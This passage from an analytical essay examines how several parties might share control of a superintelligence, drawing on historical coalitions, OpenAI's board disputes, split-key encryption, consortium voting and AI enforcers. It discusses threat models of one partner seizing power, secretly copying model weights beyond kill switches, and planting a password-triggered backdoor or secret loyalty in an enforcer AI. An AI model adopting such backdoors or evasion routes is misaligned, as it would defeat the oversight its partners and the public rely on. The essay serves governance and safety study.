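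In 36 BC Lepidus brought an army to Sicily to help Octavian defeat a common enemy, Sextus Pompey, and then claimed the island for himself. Octavian persuaded Lepidus's soldiers to change sides. He let Lepidus live but stripped him of his share of power. Antony was fighting a disastrous war against Parthia and could do nothing about it. Within five years Antony and Octavian were at war, and Octavian won the decisive battle at Actium in 31 BC.

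As in the coalition model, what mattered to Antony was who captured the expelled partner's strength. Octavian got all of Lepidus's legions.

### The Politburo and Beria

The Politburo was the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, and therefore the country. As Lenin was dying, Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces against Trotsky, who seemed the most dangerous of the possible successors. Stalin then sided with Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and turned on Bukharin in 1928. Each time, Stalin's allies helped remove people whose support they would later need.

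As general secretary, Stalin had influence over appointments throughout the party. Each rival's defeat opened positions that he could fill with his own supporters, so he gained more from it than his allies did. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find the same sequence in many dictatorships, where leaders appoint loyalists first and carry out purges later.

In their 2008 article on coalitions, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin count 40 people who joined the Politburo between 1919 and 1952. Only 12 were still alive at the end of that period. Of the 28 who had died, 17 were executed, two killed themselves, one died in prison soon after his arrest, one was assassinated, and seven died of natural causes.

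Most of the executions came in the second half of the 1930s, years after Stalin had beaten his main rivals. They are therefore stronger evidence of what a sole ruler may do to former partners than of how partners of similar strength treat each other. They also show that a partner who loses a struggle for power may later be killed.

When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria took charge of the police and security services. His colleagues disliked one another but, as the coalition model's account of the succession suggests, all had reason to fear him. Moving against him was difficult because his men guarded the Kremlin and ran the surveillance. Khrushchev sounded out the others in private and won over Georgy Malenkov, the head of government, who had been Beria's closest ally. They turned to the army, and on 26 June officers they had secretly brought into the Kremlin arrested Beria during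 a meeting. He was tried in secret and was dead by the end of the year.

The plot against Beria worked because there was a second armed force that he didn't command, and because he didn't discover the plot. A co-controller whose AI system read every message and guarded every door would be much harder to surprise.

The survivors then stopped killing those who lost. After Vyacheslav Molotov and Malenkov tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to Kazakhstan to run a power station. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. Milder punishments give a plotter less to lose, but they also make it less urgent to remove a rival before he removes you. The second effect may have been stronger here, because Brezhnev's long collective leadership followed. The leaders' memory of Stalin could also explain why that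 leadership lasted, and one country's history can't separate its influence from that of milder punishments.

### China's elders

Mao Zedong's rule changed in a similar way. Svolik cites historians who say that Mao listened to other interests within the system before 1958 and overrode them afterward. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and other veterans rebuilt a collective leadership. The party's main decision-making bodies began to meet regularly and follow formal rules, and the 1982 constitution limited the state presidency to two terms.

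In the 1980s, a group of elderly Chinese leaders, some of whom held none of the highest offices, forced out two general secretaries of the Communist Party, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. The elders' informal power could therefore override the party's formal rules, but it also restrained whoever held the top job. A leader who tried to dominate his colleagues knew that men with decades of connections in the party and army might act against him.

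Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy, Part I*, reporting on a study of China's leadership changes, describes power-sharing among the country's leaders as durable for over three decades. When Xi Jinping took over from Hu Jintao in 2012, many of the people who had held Hu in check were old or retired. Hu was unpopular and could not keep enough authority to restrain Xi. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader.

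The old guard's ageing cannot be the whole explanation. Inkstick also notes that Xi promised sweeping changes that Hu had failed to deliver, which suggests that some of the elite wanted a stronger leader. But the case shows that written limits may depend on particular people who are willing and able to enforce them. Co-controllers who rely on respected founders to settle disputes would have the same problem once those founders lost influence.

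### Why the Swiss council lasts

Switzerland has had a joint executive, the Federal Council, since 1848. Its seven members each run a department and make major decisions together. The presidency rotates every year and carries almost no extra power. Parliament elects the councillors one by one for four-year terms, and in more than 170 years it has voted out only four who wanted to stay.

The council began shortly after a civil war. The liberal winners held all seven seats until 1891, when they admitted a Catholic conservative from the losing side. The largest parties agreed on a fixed division of seats only in 1959, and parliament changed it in 2003.

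The Swiss council's success has nothing to do with the fact that seven is a stable size in the coalition model. Four councillors cannot expel the other three and share out their departments, because parliament would fill the empty seats. None of the councillors has an army, either. The Swiss army has no general in peacetime, and parliament appoints one only when war threatens. Voters can overturn many of parliament's decisions in referendums.

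The council's members keep to the rules because there are stronger institutions above them, and a seat confers too little power to be worth fighting over. The council would be a good model for a board that governs an AI system under an effective state, but it offers much less guidance for a board that has become stronger than the state.

### The disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders were already arguing about this danger when they had nothing close to AGI. In the Windows Central report *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever started the organisation in 2015 because they didn't trust Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, with the power that AGI would bring. He says they feared Hassabis might become a dictator. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later, so his account is second-hand,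 but the emails he cites, which emerged in litigation, support it.

Those emails also show that the founders soon had the same fear about each other. In 2017 they were planning a for-profit company to raise more money, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority owner. He wrote that he would clearly have control at first, but that this would change quickly as the board grew to about twelve members.

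In an email of 20 September 2017, Sutskever replied on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations showed how much it mattered to him. Sutskever also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left the board in early 2018.

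This was an almost pure commitment problem. Musk may have meant to give up control later, but Sutskever and Brockman could not have made him. They refused to give him control while they still could, and lost their largest backer.

In the next struggle, in November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority over the company but depended on others for staff and computers. On 17 November, four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

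OpenAI's board had the votes and the authority to fire Sam Altman, but it did not have the computers or the engineers' loyalty. Employees can evidently decide who wins such a dispute, at least while the company cannot run without them. Their letter demanding his return doesn't prove that they all thought he was right, since many owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

Courts and state officials still had authority over all the parties in the disputes over OpenAI. Musk sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its non-profit origins. Before OpenAI could restructure in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the new company and the right to appoint the directors. Because no party was strong enough to ignore a judge, these disputes show more about how partners quarrel over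 future control than about how they would behave once they had it.

### When rulers need no supporters

People who could change sides decided most of these struggles. Lepidus's legions deserted him, officers arrested Beria, and OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. If obedient machines did most of the work of soldiers and employees, far fewer people would be in a position to change sides.

Meng and colleagues argue that a ruler has reason to share power only if someone can credibly threaten to punish him for refusing. People can punish him by revolting or by exiting, which includes hiding wealth, withholding investment or moving away. Medieval kings granted parliaments to towns partly because merchants could hide their goods from the tax collector. Settlers in Britain's American colonies could refuse to improve their farms, or to come at all, unless they had some protection against the governor.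 These forms of exit wouldn't matter much to a ruler whose machines could farm and trade without settlers or merchants.

Oil states are perhaps the closest historical parallel, since their rulers can live off a resource that requires few workers. Several on the Arabian Peninsula give citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, which Meng and colleagues class as buying people off. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite Fails (2019), who found that higher oil income led to more personalist rule, and Boutton (2019), who found that leaders with foreign defence alliances are more likely to purge their colleagues. Boix and Svolik, however, found no clear effect of oil exports on whether dictators create legislatures. A superintelligence could resemble both oil and a foreign protector. Even the richest oil state needs guards and officials, so the parallel probably understates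 how independent a ruler with a superintelligence could become.

The precedents are a better guide to relations among the co-controllers than to their relations with everyone else. A partner is safe as long as it has something the others need and cannot take, such as a supply of essential chips. How often dictators fall is a poor guide, because it depends on how hard it is for people to organise a plot.

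A takeover by one member would probably also be faster. Stalin took about five years to defeat his main rivals after Lenin's death, and Xi's colleagues had several years to notice what was happening. Co-controllers of a superintelligence might have only the time between two versions of the system. Collective rule returned in the Soviet Union and China because Stalin and Mao died. A sole ruler might use a superintelligence to live much longer, or leave it with instructions to obey only a chosen heir.

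## Arrangements meant to make shared control last

The designers of a shared AI project could try to ensure that every partner keeps something the others need, for example by giving each one part of a key. They could also write rules for a consortium, build an AI that weighs every partner's interests, or give an AI the power to enforce the partners' agreement.

### Dividing the keys and the computers

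Threshold authorisation can protect the model's weights as well as the right to give orders. The partners encrypt the weights and split the key among themselves.

Shamir's method of splitting a key uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is the number 7, the line could start at height 7 and rise by 3 with each step, reaching heights of 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Each of three partners receives one of these points. Any two of them can redraw the line and find its starting height, which is the key. A partner who knows only that the line reaches 10 after one step has learned nothing useful, because lines through that point can start at any height. A curve that takes three points to determine would require three partners instead of two.

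The international project that Forethought outlines would have nine founding states. If technically feasible, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

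This makes a sudden seizure much less attractive, because a state that sent soldiers into a data centre would find an encrypted file on machines that the other founders could switch off. However, a rule that restrains the largest partner, the United States, can also help the smaller ones exclude it. Six of the eight other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States and run the system on their own half of the computers.

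A divided key protects the weights in storage, but computers have to decrypt them to run the system. Whoever controls those computers can then try to copy the weights. The six founders may have approved only one month of use, but a copy would keep working without their approval. If the chance of an undetected copy is 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one over five years is 45 per cent. The kill switches would not affect a copy on computers that the other partners did not know about.

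Chips that decrypt the weights internally and never release them would help, but the partners would have to trust whoever designed the chips and whoever physically held them. Cryptographers can also compute on data that stays encrypted, but this is still far too slow for a large model.

A partner with enough computers and engineers could avoid the locks by training a replacement system. Suppose this takes 100 times as much computing as the partner could secretly assemble. If better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, the partner could train the replacement after a little over four years. It might be able to do so sooner by asking the shared system for better methods.

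Divided control therefore needs a limit on training elsewhere. Members of Forethought's project would need permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggested a ceiling a thousand times lower, and said that it would have to fall further as methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would enforce such limits by tracking chips and checking their use. They would also stop research that makes the limits harder to verify. They think their plan would be technically sufficient today, but that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

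These measures can make a takeover require a year of secret preparation instead of an afternoon, which gives the other partners a chance to notice and respond. None of them permanently prevents a partner from acting alone.

### Voting shares, membership and exit

The body that governs such a project could copy Intelsat, a working precedent described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent.

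At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes and another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If a decision on matters such as the budget or launches was still blocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. A co-controllers' charter could also lower its voting threshold after a set delay to limit deadlock over routine business. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

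The United States, the strongest member, later gave up some of its power. The 1964 agreements were temporary and required a new negotiation. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States' share of the votes at 40 per cent and ended the American company's role as manager of the system.

This promise was easier to keep than most that co-controllers make, though it looks like the kind they cannot trust. Everyone had expected America's technological lead to shrink, which would put its partners in a stronger position when the new talks began. The United States gave up later influence in exchange for early control. Forethought warns that a country whose lead in AI was growing might refuse such a trade.

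Under one draft treaty for an AGI project, the members would renegotiate their arrangement and agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This timing is dangerous because the strongest member might no longer need the others by then. It would be safer to settle the permanent terms while the United States still depended on the other members' chips and chip-making equipment.

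The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's constitution or releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

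The draft treaty in the same note leaves out the second condition. If companies bought all the equity for sale, their 23 per cent would drop out of the count. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to amend the treaty without a single ally. A charter that seems to require broad consent can thus easily leave one partner in charge. Forethought expects many of the draft's specifics to be wrong, and this one would be simple to correct.

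The founding members of Forethought's project are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Countries that don't join would still get a fraction of the profits, access to some of the models, and a commitment that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they train no frontier models. Countries that break the rules would lose all AI-related trade. These terms give outsiders a reason not to race or steal, but the promise about sovereignty holds only as long as the members are willing to keep it.

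MAGIC goes further, since it would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Every country could join and share the benefits, but only carefully selected researchers would have access to the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. Members would cut off AI chips to countries that stayed outside and to members that broke the rules. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would let the work proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial.

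A single project removes the fear that a rival laboratory is about to win, but it makes control of that project far more valuable. If only some members' researchers understand the system, their governments may gain a lead over the rest. A neutral host would also have trouble stopping a great power from seizing the site. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify voting shares and explicitly leave political feasibility aside.

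Neither proposal has an exit rule, so it is unclear what happens to a departing member's part of the key or to the data centres on its territory. The remaining members could split a new key, but the old parts would still decrypt any old copy of the weights. The members would have to encrypt the weights again and make sure that nobody had kept the earlier file, which is hard to prove.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the terms for leaving an agreement matter. It allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea built up nuclear facilities while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI consortium could require longer notice and the removal of the consortium's equipment before a member leaves. But someone would have to enforce those terms against a state that had already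 decided to leave.

### One AI for several masters

Partners might have less reason to leave if the system served all of their interests. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an AI that openly serves several principals. They looked for efficient policies, meaning that no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that if principals share the same beliefs about the world, an efficient policy gives each principal's interests a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell later showed that fixed weights are generally not efficient when the principals' beliefs differ.

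In their example, Alice and Bob will share a cake whose colour they have not yet seen. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If a robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer the second policy, although neither cares about the colour. It works like a bet that each expects to win.

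The general rule resembles the way one updates a belief in the light of evidence. The AI multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that this principal had assigned to what the AI then observed. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and disagree about whether a new data centre will pass its safety test. A thinks that the probability is 0.8, and B thinks that it is 0.2. If the centre passes, the products are

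0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B.

Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 0.80 and 0.20. If A and B also assigned 0.8 and 0.2 to a second event, and it happens, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. After five such events, B's weight is about one in a thousand.

Before the first test, each partner expects a final weight of 0.68 on average, because each trusts its own forecast. Their expectations add up to 1.36, so such an agreement can appeal to both even if they could never agree on fixed shares. Critch hopes it will make joint ownership more appealing than an arms race between separate systems.

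The losing partner's willingness to comply depends partly on what it still receives with its smaller weight. If both partners value resources in proportion to their amount, the AI maximises the weighted total by giving everything to the partner with the larger weight. A single event then leaves the losing partner with nothing, and it would gain by trying to seize control even if success were very unlikely, unless failure brought further punishment.

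Partners with satiable values do much better. Under the earlier model of such values, the efficient division gives each partner a share equal to its weight. B then values its share at 97 per cent of sole control at the start, 92 per cent after one event and 86 per cent after two. By then B has lost most of its influence, but it would still attempt a seizure only if its chance of success were above 86 per cent.

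B may also suspect that it lost unfairly. Its own beliefs implied a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of two such events in a row. If B initially put the chance that A could rig them at 5 per cent, it should now put it at about 57 per cent. A might have rigged them if its engineers ran the safety tests. A partner that can influence what the AI observes can increase its own weight.

The theorem does not cover these problems. It assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and the AI's policy, and Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep active control of the system. They say that such a contract could help negotiations if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled. The parties could set a minimum weight for each of them. That would sacrifice some of the expected gain, but might be worth it to avoid leaving anyone with a reason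 to fight.

### Letting an AI enforce the agreement

An agreement would not depend on the losing partner's willingness to keep it if that partner could not break it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that parties with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems around a compromise between their interests, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. If designers can give AI any goal they choose, AI could thus solve commitment problems.

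A human enforcer may take bribes, change his mind or die. Finnveden and colleagues describe how AI enforcers could avoid these problems. An institution could store copies of the original system in many places and start a fresh one for each difficult case, since it would have had no time to drift from its purpose. Several copies could judge the case separately and then vote. If some systems had to learn on the job, others could supervise them and reset them often.

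Their central claim is that an institution of this kind could follow its original aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up. This is a claim about feasibility, and it assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. An enforcer would also have to disobey the co-controllers whenever their orders broke the agreement. The assumption that the AI obeys whoever validly commands it therefore has to change, so that after installation a command is valid only if the agreement allows it.

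If the enforcer works, a partner gains nothing by growing stronger, because it would have to defeat the enforcer as well as the other partners. The partners could also stop spending on defenses against each other. The enforcer would still have to be strong enough to deal with hidden copies of the system, and might need extensive powers to search for them.

Partners might manage without a central enforcer if their AI agents could make conditional commitments. Each side could read the other's code, and Partner A's agent would keep the agreement if Partner B's agent had the same instruction in its code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems with a much greater ability to commit than humans could avoid common failures of diplomacy. But B needs to know that A will run the code it shows, rather than a different agent on secret computers, and that A cannot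 replace the agent later.

### The danger before installation

An enforcer cannot protect the partners until it exists. In the first bargaining example, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 within a year. The range will then run from 0.8 to 1.

If the partners can install an enforcer today, they can still settle on 0.6 for A. A would like to wait for better terms, but B would attack first, and A expects only 0.5 from that fight. If the enforcer takes a year to build, A can promise to accept 0.6 when it is ready, but nothing makes A keep the promise. B then expects at most 0.2 from waiting and 0.3 from fighting now, so B attacks, even though both know that an enforcer is being built.

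The enforcer therefore prevents this war only if the partners can build it before their relative strength changes much. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that applies the same idea to rival states, accepts that one side might gain a decisive advantage while the others are still building, checking and learning to trust the system. It also expects faster change to worsen commitment problems, though higher stakes would put more pressure on everyone to negotiate.

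Split keys and consortium rules may be most useful during this period, since they would only have to last until the enforcer was ready. In the example, B would wait if such measures kept A's chance of winning below 0.7 for the year, because B could then get at least 0.3 from a settlement that equally split the savings from not fighting. The partners could also expand the enforcer's duties gradually, perhaps starting with monitoring computers and adding control of weapons later. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow into larger ones, but each transfer of power would still have to be safe for whoever gave something up.

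A deal is easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead, because a party that is clearly winning has much less reason to sign. In one scenario from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China agree to share some future resources while each is unsure which of them would otherwise dominate. A party with satiable values would much rather have a guaranteed half than an even chance of everything or nothing.

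Existing law would not hold the leader to such a deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* notes that contracts over future income are typically not enforceable under common law, so some agreements would need private arbitration and AI-assisted enforcement. *Law-Following AI 3* warns that AI agents willing to break the law could undermine agreements that parties make before AGI and must carry out afterwards. A company that had promised part of its profits might have its AI earn money elsewhere and secretly pass it to the shareholders, or corrupt the people judging the case. The proposed remedies include AI agents that obey the law, and a rule that neither side may use AI to its advantage in a dispute unless the other has free and equal access to it.

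### Who builds the enforcer, and who may change it

The partner that trains the enforcer has the best opportunity to give it a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that questioning the finished system would be a poor way to detect one. It would be safer for the partners to train the enforcer jointly, with each able to inspect the data, the computers and every change to the code. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that advanced AI systems could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights or hold weights in joint custody. It also notes that the successor could still contain subtle sabotage, and that the partners would have to verify every tool they used for verification.

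Finnveden and colleagues point out that testing also has limits, because a system could behave badly only when it sees an input that testers cannot produce. For example, it is easy to multiply two very large prime numbers but extremely hard to recover them from the product. A saboteur could choose two such primes and train the enforcer to obey anyone who presents them, and no other tester could guess that password. They propose supervising the system whenever an unfamiliar input of this kind appears and examining its internal workings for suspicious reasoning, though they are uncertain how easy future systems will be to interpret.

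Several independent checks would still help. If A has planted a flaw, and B's and C's experts each independently have a 0.7 probability of finding it, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. That figure would be much higher if B and C used the same AI to check.

More checking also extends the dangerous period. Suppose there is initially a 20 per cent chance that the enforcer secretly serves one side, and each month of testing halves that chance. If the chance of a seizure is 1 per cent a month, the combined risk is lowest after four months, at about 5 per cent. If it is 5 per cent a month, the partners should stop after one or two months and accept a combined risk of about 15 per cent. A partner whose position was improving could exploit this by demanding another round of tests, and the others would find it hard to tell whether it was being cautious or stalling.

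*Freeing Thucydides* argues that partners do not need perfect verification, only an agreement that is better than the alternative, which may be war or becoming hopelessly outgunned within months. This argument is persuasive for partners who face an immediate threat. It is weaker for a partner that already has a reliable veto over the shared system, because a flawed enforcer could permanently remove that veto.

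Once the enforcer AI is installed, the partners will meet cases that their agreement did not foresee. For example, an AI told to preserve each member's security would have to decide whether a new kind of weapon threatens it. Finnveden and colleagues note that its judgement may depend on how the facts are summarised or the order in which the arguments are presented. They suggest briefing several copies of the AI differently and letting them compare conclusions. The partners would still want to influence those briefings, since a favourable interpretation could benefit them as much as favourable terms in the agreement itself.

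Amendments pose a harder problem. If nobody can change the agreement, the partners have to live with every mistake they made under pressure. If a majority can change it, the majority can turn the enforcer against the rest. This is the old commitment problem again, except that the majority now has a much stronger weapon. If changes require unanimity, the partners again risk deadlock.

The partners could make some terms of the agreement open to amendment and others permanent. Finnveden and colleagues write that an institution can be stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes. The partners might let a majority change how computing time is divided, but not take away a member's guaranteed minimum share or its right to vote. They would then have to trust the enforcer to recognise an amendment that removes those rights indirectly,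 for example by changing who counts as a member.

Giving the enforcer a fixed term would let the partners correct mistakes, but they would be unprotected again when the term ended. A partner that expected to be the strongest by then would have little reason to renew on equal terms, and the others might act shortly before the term ended. Renewing the agreement well in advance, while the enforcer could still punish an attack, would be safer, but a partner that could refuse without penalty might prefer to wait for the term to expire.

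## Shared control compared with a single controller

If shared control can break down in any year, and sole control is permanent once someone has it, then whether sharing only postpones the struggle depends on how the yearly chance of a breakdown changes over time.

### Whether the struggle must come

If shared control always has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting 100 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, makes the same point more generally: nothing with a constant yearly risk lasts forever, be it a civilisation or the data on a hard drive.

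Now suppose the chance that shared control fails is 1 per cent a year for the first decade, 0.5 per cent a year for the second, and keeps halving every decade. The total risk over the entire future is then about the same as 20 years at 1 per cent, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. Shared control survives indefinitely with a probability of about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). If the chance still halves each decade but falls a little every year, the total risk is equivalent to about 15 years at 1 per cent, and the probability of survival rises to about 86 per cent.

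| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| The same, plus a constant 0.01% | 81% | 74% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that humanity can survive in the long run only if cumulative risk, the total over all future time, is finite. The same mathematics applies to a coalition. Suppose the risk that a coalition ends is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The total is infinite, so the coalition would eventually end, but it would still have an 81 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Anyone who says that a struggle is inevitable should therefore also estimate how soon it would happen.

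A small risk that never falls does more damage in the long run. With the extra 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only 30 per cent. In an example from Eubanks, each hard drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the owner adds one drive a year and replaces those that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data have a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. If one event could destroy all the drives, and its yearly chance never falls, the data will eventually be lost. Co-controllers who keep adding safeguards face the same problem if one partner's engineers could switch off all the safeguards.

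The risk of conflict might fall as the partners gain experience with each other, or as progress in AI slows and their relative strength changes less. An agreement that an AI enforces could reduce the risk sharply. But a new version of the system could raise it again, even after decades of calm.

Even satisfied partners may attack out of fear of each other, so a widespread belief that a struggle is coming could start one.

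Sole control might not be permanent either. If shared control has a 1 per cent chance each year of collapsing into sole control, and sole control has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of reverting to shared control, the partners share control a third of the time in the long run. Collective rule returned after Stalin and Mao, but a superintelligence could make such a return much less likely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists a global concentration of power among the events that could have extremely persistent effects.

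### The case for one secure ruler

Some people would prefer a single ruler even if shared control could last. In the LessWrong essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) argues that giving one person control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be the least bad practical option.

Herd thinks competition for power made past rulers cruel. Many risked death or torture if they lost, so they struck at anyone who might threaten them. They also needed their subjects' labour and land, and they often acted on false information. In the "Ryazan miracle", a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later production.

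A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour, and could get an honest answer to any question. Making everyone else rich would cost him almost nothing. Herd argues that most such rulers would be generous, because most people wish others more good than ill, and that they would probably become better people over decades of reflection.

Rivals who each command their own AI would instead be under pressure to attack first. Herd's earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes them as players in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because whoever attacks first probably wins.

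Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90 to 99 per cent. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to gain control at 1 to 10 per cent. He says that his uncertainty is large and that he has found almost no other close analysis of the question. His evidence is also thin in places. He discusses late Russian serfdom at some length but acknowledges that everything he knows about it comes from asking AI models.

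He concedes that a small cooperative group may be safer than one person. If the AI were built so that no member could gain from a power struggle, it could act on roughly the average of their wishes, which would remove most of the danger of having a horrible person in charge. His objection to spreading power therefore applies mainly to rival systems. It applies to people who share control of a single system only if one of them can still gain by turning on the others, and most of the safeguards in a shared project are meant to prevent that.

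### The case against

Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it. They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds before publishing *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026).

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler had more power over them and answered to nobody. His main example is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. The comparison is useful because the ruler's character is the same in both cases. But Leopold shared power with a parliament in Belgium, while in the Congo he ruled alone and made money from rubber that forced labourers collected. Either the lack of a check or the profit could explain the difference, and Herd's argument depends on its being the profit.

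A ruler who doesn't need people may have no reason to look after them. cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and this did not protect them. Herd would reply that the settlers wanted their land, and that a ruler with a superintelligence could get resources elsewhere. Even so, a rich ruler might prefer to create new beings that suit him better than existing people. A benevolent one might impose his religion or ideology on everyone. If several such rulers competed, helping ordinary people would be a disadvantage, so cousin_it expects the rulers who cared least about people to win.

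One reader of Herd's essay objected that someone who hurts others for a small profit is a bad person, even if they take no pleasure in it. Herd answered that a ruler whose AI outproduced everyone else would have no profit to seek. That answer covers wealth but not status. Another reader noted that many people who are safe and comfortable still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might control the culture to keep people's good opinion. Herd agrees that this is a concern.

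The two writers disagree less than it first appears. Both would prefer either not to build such an AI or to build one that follows human values instead of a person's orders. Herd later wrote that cousin_it was mainly warning against leaving an elite in charge, while he himself was mainly warning against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. Neither says much about a few people sharing control of one system.

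cousin_it's argument about unequal power applies to that arrangement too, since a committee of ten could be as far above everyone else as one ruler. It would differ from a single ruler in that a member who wanted to impose his religion would need other members to agree.

### The chance of violent conflict

Once one party has secure sole control, its former partners have no means to fight. But if three partners share a system today, one can gain sole control only if the others agree to hand it over or fail to stop a seizure.

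Suppose half of all attempts to gain sole control lead to violence, so that an attempt today carries a 50 per cent risk. If the partners keep sharing control, and the yearly chance of collapse starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, they have an 18 per cent chance of ever facing such an attempt and a 9 per cent risk of violence. If the chance of collapse stays at 1 per cent a year, the total risk of violence approaches 50 per cent only after centuries. If the chance of collapse does halve each decade, sharing control leads to more expected harm from violence only if it makes the later struggle more than five times as destructive, which could happen if the partners spent the time building better weapons.

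If one company or state builds the system alone, there is no internal struggle to postpone, and the danger comes from those it leaves out. Forethought warns that if a project might become a world government, countries outside it could steal the model's weights, cut corners on the safety of their own AI, or launch a military strike. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that merging the Western projects might lead China to speed up its own work, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A consortium would face fewer hostile outsiders.

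### The chance that the worst candidate rules

Suppose each of five candidates independently has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, meaning that they would use a superintelligence to make others suffer. A single ruler chosen at random from the five has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent. If all five share control and any order needs three votes, the chance that malevolent members hold a majority is only about 0.1 per cent. A malevolent member without a majority could still do harm, for example by blocking aid to people they hate, but could not order an atrocity alone.

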